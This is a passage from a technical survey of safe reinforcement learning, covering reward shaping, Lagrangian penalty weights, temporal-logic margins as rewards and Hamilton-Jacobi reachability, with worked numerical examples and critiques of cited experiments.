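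Early convergence doesn't imply a good policy. The baseline agent had the highest final score on the standard reward, and the others generally drove further below the limits. Qian and Mitsch conclude that their partly automatic rewards generally maintain the safety of hand-tuned ones. That would save engineers work, but it doesn't show that the agents became safer.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

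Potential-based shaping, the last design in the table, rewards changes in the margin instead of its level. It must penalize falls as well as reward rises. Otherwise, the car could speed up and brake repeatedly, collecting a reward each time its margin rose. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a similar case in which an agent learned to ride a bicycle in circles. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), preventing this without discounting requires the extra rewards around any closed loop of states to add up to zero.

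Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general result. One chooses a function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, these payments add the following to the return:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

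The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The terms for later states cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀) and γᵀΦ(s_T) after T steps. If Φ is bounded and γ is less than 1, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't affect. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's return from that state by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

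If runs end after a finite number of steps, the result requires Φ to be zero in the final state. Otherwise, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) may favour some policies over others. The potential must also depend only on the state. Qian and Mitsch calculate their potential from the previous action and the state in which the agent chose it, so the state must include both.

Ng and colleagues also proved, conversely, that any other change to the reward, except rescaling the whole reward or adding a constant, can make a worse policy optimal unless one knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their work by describing all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a particular task.

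Shaping can still make learning much easier. The course notes *Reward Shaping* consider a potential equal to the best return achievable from each state. With that potential, the best achievable shaped return is zero from every state. The agent no longer has to look ahead, because the action with the highest immediate shaped reward is also the best in the long run. A safety margin only roughly predicts future returns, but it can still help the agent early in training.

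However, if the original reward does not account for safety, shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged cannot make that policy safe. Suppose the stop-line agent is rewarded for getting past the line quickly and not penalized for crossing it. Its best policy is to drive straight through. Adding a potential based on the margin rewards the agent for slowing down, but these rewards, once discounted, cancel over the run, so driving through remains the best policy. The original reward must already make violations worse for the agent than compliance, for instance through a capped penalty. A potential can then help the agent find the safe policy sooner.

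In the 2023 experiment, as Qian and Mitsch describe it, the margin replaced the standard speeding penalty in the potential-based design as well. That left the symmetrical speed term and the penalties for energy and jerky driving, none of which treats breaking a speed limit as worse than driving too slowly. Exact shaping would not have changed the best policy for that reward, safe or not, yet the agent satisfied the monitor. The monitor's lenient setting may explain this. The energy penalty may also have held the speed down, or training may have ended before the agent found the best policy.

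The shaping was also not exact. Qian and Mitsch set γ to 1 in the shaping formula and so paid Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the learner, whose other settings they took from LongiControl, discounted by 0.99. The payment splits into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets is potential-based shaping and cancels over the run. The rest adds up to

(1 − γ)(Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …).

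This rewards the margin itself, without a cap, so it restores some of the incentive for excessive caution. With γ = 0.99, the agent receives 1% of its current margin as reward at every step.

In this experiment, the effect was probably small. In a 50 km/h zone, driving 1 m/s further below the limit lowers the reward by about 0.07 per step through the speed term. When the speed limit is the monitor's tightest requirement, the leftover reward makes up only 0.01 of that. It could change which of two ways of driving earns more if their task rewards are almost equal, but it would not make slow driving worthwhile by itself. Because of the mismatch in γ, the theorem doesn't strictly cover the 2023 agent, but the mismatch is unlikely to account for the agent's caution. Repeating the training with γ = 0.99 in both places would show how much difference it made.

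### Choosing the weight of the penalty

If the reward includes a penalty for violations, the designer must choose how much weight to give it relative to the task. The total reward can be written as the task reward minus λ times the violation, where λ is that weight. Qian and Mitsch saw brief violations when the penalty was too low.

Suitable weights vary widely between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated tasks. The agent kept more than 75% of the return it earned without a penalty at weights up to 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. A weight of 30 was thus acceptable in two tasks, but at that weight the agent lost at least a quarter of its return in two others.

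Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed weight is usually unsuitable for a non-negotiable requirement. The weight sets how much performance is traded for fewer violations, but nobody knows in advance what level of compliance a given weight will produce. In one of their examples, an engineer needs seven complete training runs to find a weight that makes half of a network's parameters zero.

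Sometimes no weight works. Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which a single setting x, between 0° and 90°, determines both a quantity to minimise, cos x, and a quantity to limit, sin x. If the first represents delay and the second represents risk, which must not exceed 0.5, the best permitted setting is 30°, with a delay of about 0.87. But minimising cos x + c · sin x gives 90° for every weight c below 1 and 0° for every weight above 1. The risk at 90° is 1, twice the limit, while 0° removes the risk but gives the longest possible delay.

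A reinforcement learning agent can also choose between policies at random. If it uses each extreme policy in half the runs, the average risk is exactly 0.5 and the average delay is only 0.5. But half the runs then carry the full risk, which is unacceptable if the limit must hold in every run.

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the requirement separate from the task reward and adjusts the weight during training. The engineer states the largest acceptable average violation, ε. The Lagrangian method, named after the mathematician Lagrange, then repeatedly applies the update

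λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured violation − ε)),

where η is a step size. With η = 0.5 and ε = 1, a measured violation of 3 raises λ from 2 to 3. If the violation then falls to 0.4, λ drops to 2.7. A fixed weight is the special case η = 0. On a classification task, Ramirez and colleagues found that this method met its target across a broad range of step sizes, while none of the fixed weights they tried did. The task involved no agent, though, and so no violations in an environment during training.

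With agents, the weight tends to oscillate. It keeps growing while the violation exceeds ε, so by the time the agent complies, the weight is too high and the agent becomes overcautious. The weight then falls until the violations return. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reduced these oscillations by making the weight also depend on the current violation and how fast it is changing, a principle used in industrial controllers. The method set a new best result on Safety Gym, a collection of simulated safety tasks. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) still treats oscillation as an unsolved problem, with or without this change. It reports smaller oscillations with a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances, again only in simulation.

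*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared return and cost across eight safety tasks and found that the results were highly sensitive to the weight. This sensitivity is a good reason not to guess the weight, and it makes oscillation more serious, since even a modest swing can change how the agent behaves.

Adjusting the weight automatically doesn't remove all the tuning either. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* uses the result of its sweep of fixed weights as both the upper limit on the weight and the step size for automatic updates. The average weight peaked at 25% to 46% of that limit, then slowly declined.

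The Lagrangian method can use a monitor's margin directly by counting the size of each negative margin as the violation. But the multiplier λ scales the whole margin, so it can't correct an imbalance within the margin, such as 1 m counting as much as 1 m/s. Correcting this would take a separate constraint, with its own weight, for each requirement.

Limiting the average violation also differs from forbidding every violation. With ε set to zero, which seems to forbid any violation, the weight can rise but never fall, because the measured violation can't be negative. Even a violation that no policy could have prevented raises the weight permanently, and a very high weight can stop the agent from exploring. A positive ε lets the weight fall again but allows some violations. Other methods therefore constrain the look-ahead margin of each state, which shows whether the agent can still avoid a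 violation from there.

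## Rewards from margins over whole trajectories

A monitor checks one action at a time, so its margin can go directly into the reward for that action. A temporal-logic formula, however, applies to a whole run. For example, the trajectory margin of "always d ≥ 0" is the smallest value of d during the run. This margin is awkward to use as a reward because learning algorithms add rewards up, whereas "always" takes a minimum. The minimum may also have occurred in a state the agent can no longer observe.

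### Adding up margins

Suppose a robot's margin is its distance in metres from the edge of a forbidden zone, negative inside it. In one four-step run the margins are 5, 5, 5 and −1, so the robot ends up inside. In another they are all 1, so the robot stays out. The trajectory margins are −1 and 1, which ranks the safe run higher. But an agent that receives the margin as a reward at every step collects 14 in the first run and 4 in the second, so it learns to prefer the run that enters the zone.

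Discounting barely changes this. With γ = 0.99, the totals are 13.9 and 3.9. A designer could multiply negative margins by a weight, but the weight would have to exceed 11 to rank these two runs correctly. If the runs lasted 200 steps, with the same single violation at the end, it would have to exceed 795.

Other payments work better, at least for short runs:

| What the agent receives at each step | Total for 5, 5, 5, −1 | Total for 1, 1, 1, 1 |
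|---|---|---|
| The margin r | 14 | 4 |
| The smallest margin so far | 14 | 4 |
| The change in the smallest margin so far | −1 | 1 |
| The margin, capped at zero | −1 | 0 |
| −e^(−r) | −2.74 | −1.47 |

The rewards in the third row add up to exactly the trajectory margin. The agent first receives 5, then nothing for two steps, then −6 when the smallest margin drops from 5 to −1. The sum matches only without discounting. If the drop came at step 200 and γ were 0.99, the −6 would count as only −0.8, and the unsafe run would again score higher.

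Capping margins at zero, as Qian and Mitsch did with their monitor, gives a total of zero exactly when every step is safe. However, the total adds up all violations instead of reflecting only the worst one. Four steps at −1 give a lower total than one step at −3, even though the robot goes three times as deep into the zone at −3. Capping also doesn't help with "eventually", because a robot that hasn't reached its goal yet has not violated anything.

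The last row comes from the smoothed minimum, which takes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The logarithm doesn't affect which run scores higher, so a designer can drop it and use the exponentials as step-by-step rewards. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) notes that Aksaray and colleagues had used the smoothed form to adapt trajectory margins to Q-learning.

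This reward can also rank long runs in the wrong order. Over 200 steps, the safe run, which stays at 1, scores −73.6, while the unsafe run, with 199 steps at 5 and one at −1, scores −4.1. A reward of −e^(−3r) ranks them correctly, with about −10 for the safe run and −20 for the unsafe one. But a violation of 10 metres would then receive a reward of about −10 trillion, and a neural network is hard to train on rewards of such different sizes. A learner's update rule can also use a minimum instead of a sum, as methods based on the look-ahead margin do.

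### The same state with different pasts

Two cars are 20 metres from the stop line, both travelling at 10 m/s. The speed limit is 15 m/s. One car drove at 17 m/s a few seconds ago, so its trajectory margin can't rise above −2. The other has kept to the limit and can still finish with a positive margin. Because their current states are identical, a Q-learning table has a single entry for both, which ends up as an average that is wrong for both cars.

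The best action can also depend on the past. A robot that has already passed within half a metre of an obstacle gains nothing by staying further than that from the next one, since its minimum margin is already 0.5 metres. If its smallest margin so far were 3 metres, passing closer than that to the next obstacle would lower the minimum. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) gives an example with goals instead of obstacles. If the task is to reach region A and then region B, the policy needs a record of whether the agent has been to A.

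Most learning algorithms assume that the current state and action determine what to expect next, and the reward in such tasks violates this assumption. One remedy is to evaluate complete runs without estimating the value of individual states. Another is to add enough history to the state for the assumption to hold.

### Paying once at the end

Li and colleagues took the first approach. They defined a temporal logic for runs of any finite length, so that an engineer doesn't have to set a deadline for every subtask, and used the trajectory margin as the only reward. Their learning algorithm, relative entropy policy search, works as follows:

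1. The robot performs several runs with the current policy, which includes some randomness.
2. A computer calculates the margin R of each run.
3. Each run receives a weight proportional to e^(R/η), where the algorithm chooses η to limit how far the policy can change in one update.
4. The new policy parameters are the weighted average of those used in the runs.

With η = 1, a run with margin 1 counts about 7.4 times as much as a run with margin −1. Nothing has to be added up over time, so the sum no longer conflicts with the minimum. However, every action in a run gets the same credit. If the robot avoids all the obstacles and then drops what it is carrying, the low margin also counts against the actions that avoided the obstacles.

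The first experiments used a simulated arm with three joints. In the easier task the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In the harder task it had to avoid three obstacles while visiting three goals in a fixed order, without returning to any of them. Li and colleagues compared the margin with two hand-written rewards: one gave fixed values for reaching goals and hitting obstacles, and the other changed continuously with distance.

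Rewarding the margin gave the best results in both tasks. A continuous reward with carefully tuned coefficients did about as well in the easier task but much worse in the harder one, where the arm learned nothing useful from the fixed rewards. Li and colleagues scored all the policies by their trajectory margins, which favours the agent trained on that measure. They argue that it is the fairest common scale because a positive margin proves that the run met the specification. They don't report how many runs met it in these two tasks.

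They do report successes for a Baxter robot that learned to put a slice of bread into a toaster. The specification required the robot to avoid the table and the toaster, reach the slot, and keep its gripper closed until it got there and open afterwards. The robot trained for 80 updates of ten runs each, with the toaster removed and a penalty for entering the space it would occupy. The finished policy succeeded in all ten test trials. A policy trained on a hand-written reward failed because it never learned when to open the gripper.

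Ten successes are encouraging but don't establish high reliability, since a policy that works three times out of four would succeed every time in about 6% of ten-trial tests. The published reward formula also takes the larger of the gripper's two margins, which becomes negative only if the gripper is in both forbidden regions at once. To keep the gripper out of both regions, the formula should take the smaller margin. The discrepancy may be a misprint, since the reward was meant to follow mechanically from the specification.

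Li and colleagues see the minimum as an advantage because it directs learning towards whichever requirement the robot currently meets least well. In the hand-written reward, three coefficients set the balance between reaching the slot and timing the gripper, and trying many combinations on a physical robot was impractical. But the minimum works this way only if the requirements use comparable scales. The gripper's position ran from 0 to 100, so Li and colleagues had to rescale it by hand to match the other quantities.

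### Keeping a record of the past

In 2016, Aksaray and colleagues made the recent history part of the state, so the agent chooses its action based on its last several positions instead of only its current one. In *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh object that the number of states grows exponentially with the length of time the formula covers. A robot with four possible moves, for example, can take more than a million different ten-move routes from one starting square. Meng and colleagues add that the method handles only formulas with up to two layers of temporal operators.

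The agent often needs only a short summary of the past. For "always", this is the smallest margin so far, and for "eventually", the largest. For "reach A and then B", it is a flag that records whether the agent has reached A. If all the requirements are yes-or-no conditions, an automaton can keep this summary by moving from one numbered state to another as events occur. Researchers call the automaton a reward machine when it also determines the reward.

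Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, add registers to the automaton so that it can also store numbers. After every action, their monitor scales the measured quantities to values between 0 and 1. It then updates the smallest or largest value so far for each part of the formula, combines these into one value, and multiplies that by a weight to get the reward. Software builds the monitor from the formula, and the number of states in the monitor grows only in proportion to the formula's length.

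The agent now gets a reward at every step, but for "always" that reward is the smallest value so far. Summing these rewards brings back the case in the second row of the table. On the scale from 0 to 1, the total is 3 for a run with values 1, 1, 1 and 0, but only 0.8 for a run that stays at 0.2 for four steps. Adalat and Belardinelli partly correct this with a veto. Once the agent violates a safety formula, it receives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the run, and the rewards from all other formulas stop.

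The veto penalizes early violations much more than late ones. In a run of 200 steps, an agent that breaks the rule at step 10 loses 190 steps of reward, while one that breaks it at the last step loses almost nothing. A large negative reward would help, but the designer would have to choose its size.

The scaled values also lack a margin's sign, which shows whether a statement is true or false. In the cart-pole task, where a cart must keep a pole upright, a pole tilted halfway to its limit has a value of 0.5 for "balanced". The value of "not balanced" is 1 minus that, so it is also 0.5, even though the pole is still balanced.

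The definition of the enlarged state is a more serious problem. It contains the environment's state and the automaton's position but not the registers. Two runs with smallest values of 0.2 and 0.9 can therefore be in the same enlarged state and receive different rewards for the same action. Adalat and Belardinelli present a theorem that an optimal policy needs only this enlarged state, but they assume in the proof that the enlarged state determines the reward. Including the registers would make this assumption true, but it would also make the state considerably larger, because each register can hold any number between 0 and 1.

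### Scoring part of a run

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh wanted an agent to learn during a run, rather than from one final score that affects every action equally. Their method applies to formulas of the form "always A" or "eventually A". It records a short stretch of the run, then gives each state in the stretch a reward equal to the margin of A from that state to the end of the stretch. An action that causes trouble ten steps later therefore receives a lower reward, if both fall within the same stretch.

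This removes the outer "always" from the calculation, and the learner adds up what remains, so 5, 5, 5 and −1 again sum to 14. Rewards near the end of a stretch are also calculated from few measurements. For example, if A is "reach the goal within five steps", the last state earns a good reward only if the robot is already at the goal.

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh tested the method on the cart-pole task. Under the usual reward, which gives 1 for each step in which the pole and cart stay within wide limits, the agent learned to let the cart drift slowly until time ran out. Their specification set tighter limits and required the cart to nearly stop at least once in every 15 steps. Early in training, the agent trained on this specification balanced the pole for longer than the other agent. The two agents had different limits as well as different kinds of reward, so the comparison doesn't show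 how much the temporal logic contributed.

In the second test, a simulated drone had to come within 5 centimetres of a target within five seconds while turning no faster than 5 degrees a second. It trained in stretches of 100 steps of 5 milliseconds each. Each stretch lasted only half a second, a tenth of the deadline, so the reward could not reflect whether the drone would arrive in time. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh report faster learning and a higher normalised reward than with a hand-tuned formula. But each agent's curve shows its own reward, so the curves don't show which drone flies better, even when both are scaled from 0 to 1.

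*Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications* (Singh and Saha, 2025) also scores part of a run at a time. At each step, the agent receives a score for up to the last 20 steps. The learning algorithm still receives only the current state, though the reward also depends on earlier ones. With such short periods, the current state probably contains much of the relevant information about those earlier states, but not all of it.

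Their score is the smoothed average from their earlier work. With their settings, an unsafe run with margins 5, 5, 5 and −1 scores about 2.0, while a safe run with four margins of 1 scores 1.0. The unsafe run also scores higher when the learner adds up margins directly.

Singh and Saha compared this score with four others in six simulated tasks where a robot must move forward. In five of them, the robot must also meet a safety requirement, such as staying upright. They tested each finished controller in 100 runs and used the ordinary minimum to determine which runs were safe.

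| Task | Distance, trained on the ordinary minimum | Safe runs | Distance, trained on Singh and Saha's average | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 12.1 | 99 | 17.3 | 100 |
| Ant | 35.0 | 99 | 85.0 | 100 |
| Walker | 8.6 | 99 | 18.7 | 100 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 100 | 7.2 | 99 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 | 99 | 26.8 | 100 |

The new score made the robots travel further, in several cases more than twice as far, but it made almost no difference to safety. With the ordinary minimum, at least 99 of 100 runs were already safe. Robots that hardly moved could also stay safe easily, and the swimmer trained on the ordinary minimum drifted backwards but was safe in every run.

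A score whose sign always shows whether a trajectory satisfies the formula did not guarantee a safe controller either. The hopper and walker trained on Mehdipour and colleagues' average, which has this property, violated their safety requirements in all 100 runs. Singh and Saha's average lacks the property, but controllers trained on it were safe in nearly every run. The simulators may account for some of this. In the standard versions of Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, a fall ends the run, so an agent earning positive rewards has a strong reason to stay upright even if its score could stay positive despite a brief violation.

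The differences in distance are less certain than 100 test runs suggest, because those runs vary the conditions for one finished controller and don't show how much the result would change if the training were repeated. In the sixth task, HalfCheetah, Singh and Saha's score reached a distance of 542 after a million training steps in the comparison, but 416 after the same number of steps in a separate experiment on longer training. The best competing score reached 471, so the ranking depends on which figure one uses. Singh and Saha also tuned their two settings on these tasks but took the settings for two competing scores from earlier papers.

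Small changes to the specification could matter more than the choice of score. When the hopper had to advance more than 0.5 units within ten steps, it covered a distance of 20.7 and was safe in every run. When Singh and Saha raised the requirement to 1 unit, it failed to move forward and was unsafe in all 100 runs, although they had argued that an agent can learn good behaviour from a specification too strict to satisfy.

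### Choosing a timetable first

Much of the difficulty comes from operators that leave the timing open. "Reach A and reach B within 160 steps" doesn't specify the order or the exact times, so it is unclear what the robot should be doing at step 50. Meng and colleagues' method, Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization (TGPO), first chooses a timetable, such as A at step 35 and B at step 120. Under that timetable, the robot should have reached A by step 50 and be heading for B.

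The state includes the time, the number of goals reached and a flag for each safety constraint that records whether the robot has violated it. The agent receives a reward at every step for being close to its current goal, a bonus for each goal reached, another for completing the task without a violation, and a penalty once a flag shows a violation. At the last step it also receives the trajectory margin. The enlarged state and the timetable determine every reward except the trajectory margin, which depends on the smallest and largest values over the whole run, so the reward still depends on history at the last step only.

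A flag needs much less memory than a running minimum, but it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a large safety margin. The agent receives the penalty at every step after a violation, so an early violation reduces the total reward more than a late one, as with Adalat and Belardinelli's veto. The designer also has to choose weights for the four parts of the reward, which brings back some of the hand-tuning that a formula was supposed to replace.

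TGPO searches for good timetables using its critic, a network that learns to predict the return from a given state. The search is random but favors timetables for which the critic predicts a high return. Because the critic is unreliable early in training, TGPO also tries timetables at random and keeps those that produced the best margins. When the robot performs the task, it compares several timetables and follows the one with the highest predicted return.

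Meng and colleagues tested TGPO in five simulated environments, ranging from a point moving in a plane to a four-legged robot with a 29-dimensional state. They report an average improvement of 31.6% in task success rate over the best competing method, with the largest gains in complex systems and long tasks. A run succeeds if it satisfies the formula, so success rate is more informative than distance covered. But a missed goal and a collision both count as failures, so a higher success rate doesn't by itself show how many collisions TGPO prevented. TGPO also changes the state, the reward and the choice of goals together, so its lead over other methods can't be credited to the reward alone.

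The method doesn't yet handle formulas that contain "or" or have the form "always eventually". The second restriction excludes many ongoing requirements, such as always returning to a charger within the next 50 steps. Meng and colleagues explain that such a formula would need a separate time variable for every moment at which the requirement applies.

### Graded rewards compared with yes-or-no rewards

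An agent rewarded only for satisfying the whole formula may never receive a reward. Adalat and Belardinelli tested how much a graded value helps by training agents in 12 simulated tasks with three kinds of reward: the task's own hand-written reward, a yes-or-no monitor and their graded monitor. They measured "task completion", a score from 0 to 100% at the end of each run, and averaged it over training. The average therefore reflects how quickly an agent learned as well as how good it became.

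The graded monitor beat the yes-or-no monitor in 11 of the 12 tasks, but often narrowly. These six results show the range:

| Task | Hand-written reward | Yes-or-no monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Island Navigation | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
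| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The benefit of a graded reward is clearest in Acrobot, where a motor at the joint between two hanging rods has to swing the lower one up to a target height. An agent that moves at random rarely reaches that height, so a yes-or-no reward gives it almost nothing to learn from, whereas a graded reward increases with every centimetre the rod rises. However, Adalat and Belardinelli also gave the graded monitor an extra reward for upward speed and five times the weight for height, so the difference of 90 percentage points is partly due to a better specification.

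In small grid worlds, a graded reward helps less and can mislead. The shortest path to the goal may run through a wall or a hole in the ice, so an agent rewarded for getting closer spends time in places that lead nowhere. Adalat and Belardinelli say this is why the differences are smaller in such tasks. They also claim that a graded monitor should always do at least as well as a yes-or-no one, but their own Frozen Lake result contradicts this. The graded monitor did about three percentage points worse there, far more than the reported uncertainty of 0.1.

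The hand-written reward came first in nine tasks. Some of those rewards use information about the environment that the monitors didn't have, and people have refined many of them over years. In Li and colleagues' harder arm task, by contrast, even a carefully tuned reward did worse than the margin. An engineer with a good reward for a simple task may gain little by replacing it with a formula. A formula is more useful when the task has several stages or nobody has found a good reward yet, provided the formula's basic quantities measure real progress.

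None of this shows that graded rewards make agents safer. Task completion in the cart-pole task, for example, averages how upright the pole is and how close the cart is to its target, so good position can make up for poor balance. Testing safety would require counting violations under both kinds of reward across several training runs, with the same formula and weights.

### Training an agent to cause failures

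Engineers can also use the same number to find faults by reversing its sign. They keep the controller they want to test unchanged and train a second agent to control its surroundings, such as the wind, the road surface or another vehicle. The second agent's reward is minus the first system's trajectory margin. If the stop-line car stops 2.5 metres short, the agent receives −2.5, and if a late gust pushes the car 0.3 metres over the line, it receives 0.3. The agent can therefore learn from a near miss that it is getting closer, which it could not learn from a plain "no crash". Adding up margins is as harmful here as before. With the signs reversed, the robot's unsafe run totals −14 and its safe run −4, so an agent rewarded at every step scores higher by keeping the robot one metre from the zone than by driving it inside. Giving the reward at the end avoids this. Engineers also have to limit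 what the agent may do, since any car will cross the line if its brakes stop working. A failure within those limits is a counterexample but, as with any falsification, finding none does not prove that the system is safe.

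## Margins that look ahead to unavoidable violations

A car is 20 metres from the stop line and travelling at 15 m/s. Its present margin, the distance to the line, is +20 metres, but at its maximum braking of 5 m/s² it needs 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop. The violation is therefore already unavoidable, although the margin is still positive. Even with full braking, the car will cross the line in two seconds and stop 2.5 metres beyond it.

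The look-ahead margin of this state is −2.5. It is the worst present margin that will still occur if the agent acts as safely as it can from now on. If g(s) is the present margin in state s, then

V(s) = max over policies of [min over all times t ≥ 0 of g(s_t)].

For a car moving towards the line, this equals d − v²/10. The agent can still avoid a violation if the value is positive, but not if it is negative. Unlike a trajectory margin, V depends only on the present state and what can follow from it, so the learner needs no record of the past.

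A discounted sum of penalties also counts future violations, but gives less weight to more distant ones. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 counts as only 0.13 if the car crosses the line in 200 steps. The sum is also zero in every state from which the agent stays safe, whether it has one metre to spare or fifty. If a network estimates the sum at 0.05, an engineer can't tell whether that reflects a distant violation or an error in the estimate. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add that limiting an average cost averages the danger over the whole run, although a collision takes only a moment.

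### Working backwards from a violation

An agent can't change its present margin, only the state it moves to next. The look-ahead margin therefore satisfies

V(s) = min{g(s), max over actions of V(s′)},

where s′ is the next state. Control engineers solve this equation, or its continuous-time version, under the name Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. In the basic method, a computer sets V equal to g at every point of a grid of states, then applies the equation repeatedly until the numbers stop changing.

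The grid soon becomes too large as the number of quantities grows. With 100 values for each quantity, the car's distance and speed require 10,000 points, and six quantities require a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit of grid methods at six quantities.

Reinforcement learning needs no grid, because it updates its estimates from the states the agent visits. But the equation above gives correct values only if the initial estimates are suitable. Suppose every estimate starts at −100. A car parked 20 metres from the line should have the value 20, but the update gives min{20, −100} = −100, however often the computer repeats it. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues point out in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) that any constant below the lowest possible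 margin solves the equation. A neural network starts from random weights, so nothing prevents it from converging to one of these false solutions.

### The discounted safety equation

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, made the problem learnable with a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), max over actions of V(s′)}.

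One can read γ as the probability that the run continues. With probability 1 − γ, the run ends immediately and the value is the present margin. Otherwise, the value is the lower of the present margin and the best value the agent can reach next.

For the parked car with γ = 0.9, the first term moves the estimate away from −100. The next estimates are 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × (−100) = −88 and then −77.2. The error starts at 120 and shrinks by a tenth with each update, so the estimate approaches 20.

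Repeated updates bring the estimates to a single solution in every state, from any starting point. If two sets of estimates differ by at most e in any state, their maximums over actions also differ by at most e, and taking the minimum with the same g(s) can't widen that gap. Multiplying by γ reduces the gap to at most γe, and adding (1 − γ)g(s) to both leaves it unchanged. An update that shrinks gaps in this way is called a contraction.

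The car's braking run makes a small example. With one-second steps, full braking from 20 metres takes it to 7.5, 0 and −2.5 metres, where it stays. Full braking is the best action throughout, since it keeps the car further from the line at every later moment than any other action would. Starting from V = g with γ = 0.9, the updates give:

| Time braking | Present margin g | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
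|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 | 8.75 | 2.68 | 0.85 |
| 1 s | 7.5 | 0.75 | −1.28 | −1.28 |
| 2 s | 0 | −2.25 | −2.25 | −2.25 |
| 3 s | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Information about the violation moves back one state per update. The values stop changing after three updates, but the value at 20 metres is +0.85 instead of −2.5. The positive sign wrongly indicates that the car is safe when it can no longer avoid a violation.

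### The error from discounting

The equation mixes in the present margin, which is never lower than the worst margin still to come. Its solution can therefore overestimate safety, which is the dangerous kind of error, but never underestimate it.

Raising γ reduces the error. With γ = 0.99, the same table would end at −2.15 for the car at 20 metres. But the discount applies once per step, so a controller that acts ten times a second needs a higher γ than one that acts once a second. With steps of a tenth of a second and γ = 0.99, the value is about −0.3 at 20 metres and +0.7 at 21 metres. At 15 m/s, the equation therefore wrongly classifies every distance between about 20.3 and 22.5 metres as safe. With γ = 0.999, this band shrinks from 2.2 metres to about 23 centimetres.

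Learning slows as γ approaches 1. Reducing an initial error to a tenth of its size takes about 230 updates of every state with γ = 0.99 and about 2,300 with γ = 0.999. A common compromise is to start with a low γ and raise it towards 1 during training.

Akametalu and colleagues had used a different discounted equation, for which they could bound the error. They subtract the largest possible margin, L, from every margin so that none is positive, and then shrink each result according to how far in the future it occurs. Their value is also too optimistic, but in a safe state the error is no more than L(1 − e^(−λT)), where λ is the discount rate and T is the longest time the system can take to reach its worst point. Any state whose value exceeds this bound is therefore certainly safe.

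In a test on a double integrator, a point whose acceleration the controller sets, λ was 0.1 and T was 2, so a state needed a value above 18% of L to count as safe. The method gave one boundary inside the true safe set and one outside it, and both moved closer to the true boundary as λ fell. Using the bound requires knowing T, which is easy for a braking car but may be hard for a walking robot.

Fisac and colleagues compared their learned values with exact and numerical solutions for small systems, then applied the method to simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. According to Ganai and colleagues, the largest system was a jumping version of HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot.

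### Reaching a goal safely

An agent that only maximises its look-ahead margin has no reason to go anywhere. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, added a goal. Let ℓ(s) be positive when the agent is inside a target region and negative outside it. The agent succeeds if it reaches the target at some time without a violation up to then, and the discounted equation becomes

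V(s) = (1 − γ) min{ℓ(s), g(s)} + γ min{g(s), max{ℓ(s), max over actions of V(s′)}}.

The inner maximum lets the agent either count its present position as success or continue towards a better one. The minimum with g(s) cancels that success if the agent is in violation.

Here discounting errs on the safe side. It mixes in the value of ending the run now, which is never higher than the true value because an agent that hadn't yet reached its target would have failed. Suppose a car is 25 metres from the line at 15 m/s, and its target is a speed below 1 m/s, with ℓ = 1 − v. The car can stop with 2.5 metres to spare, so its undiscounted value is +1. With one-second steps, the discounted value is −1.8 for γ = 0.9 and +0.7 for γ = 0.99. The lower γ causes a false alarm, but no value of γ makes a hopeless state look safe. Hsu and colleagues proved this in general, and showed that the set of states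 accepted as safe grows towards the true set as γ approaches 1.

A designer can use this to get a cautious answer to a pure safety question by choosing a target where the agent can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still before the line. The choice matters because the equation ignores everything that happens after the agent reaches the target. If the target were "within 5 metres of the line", a car that got there at 15 m/s would count as a success even though it could not stop before the line.

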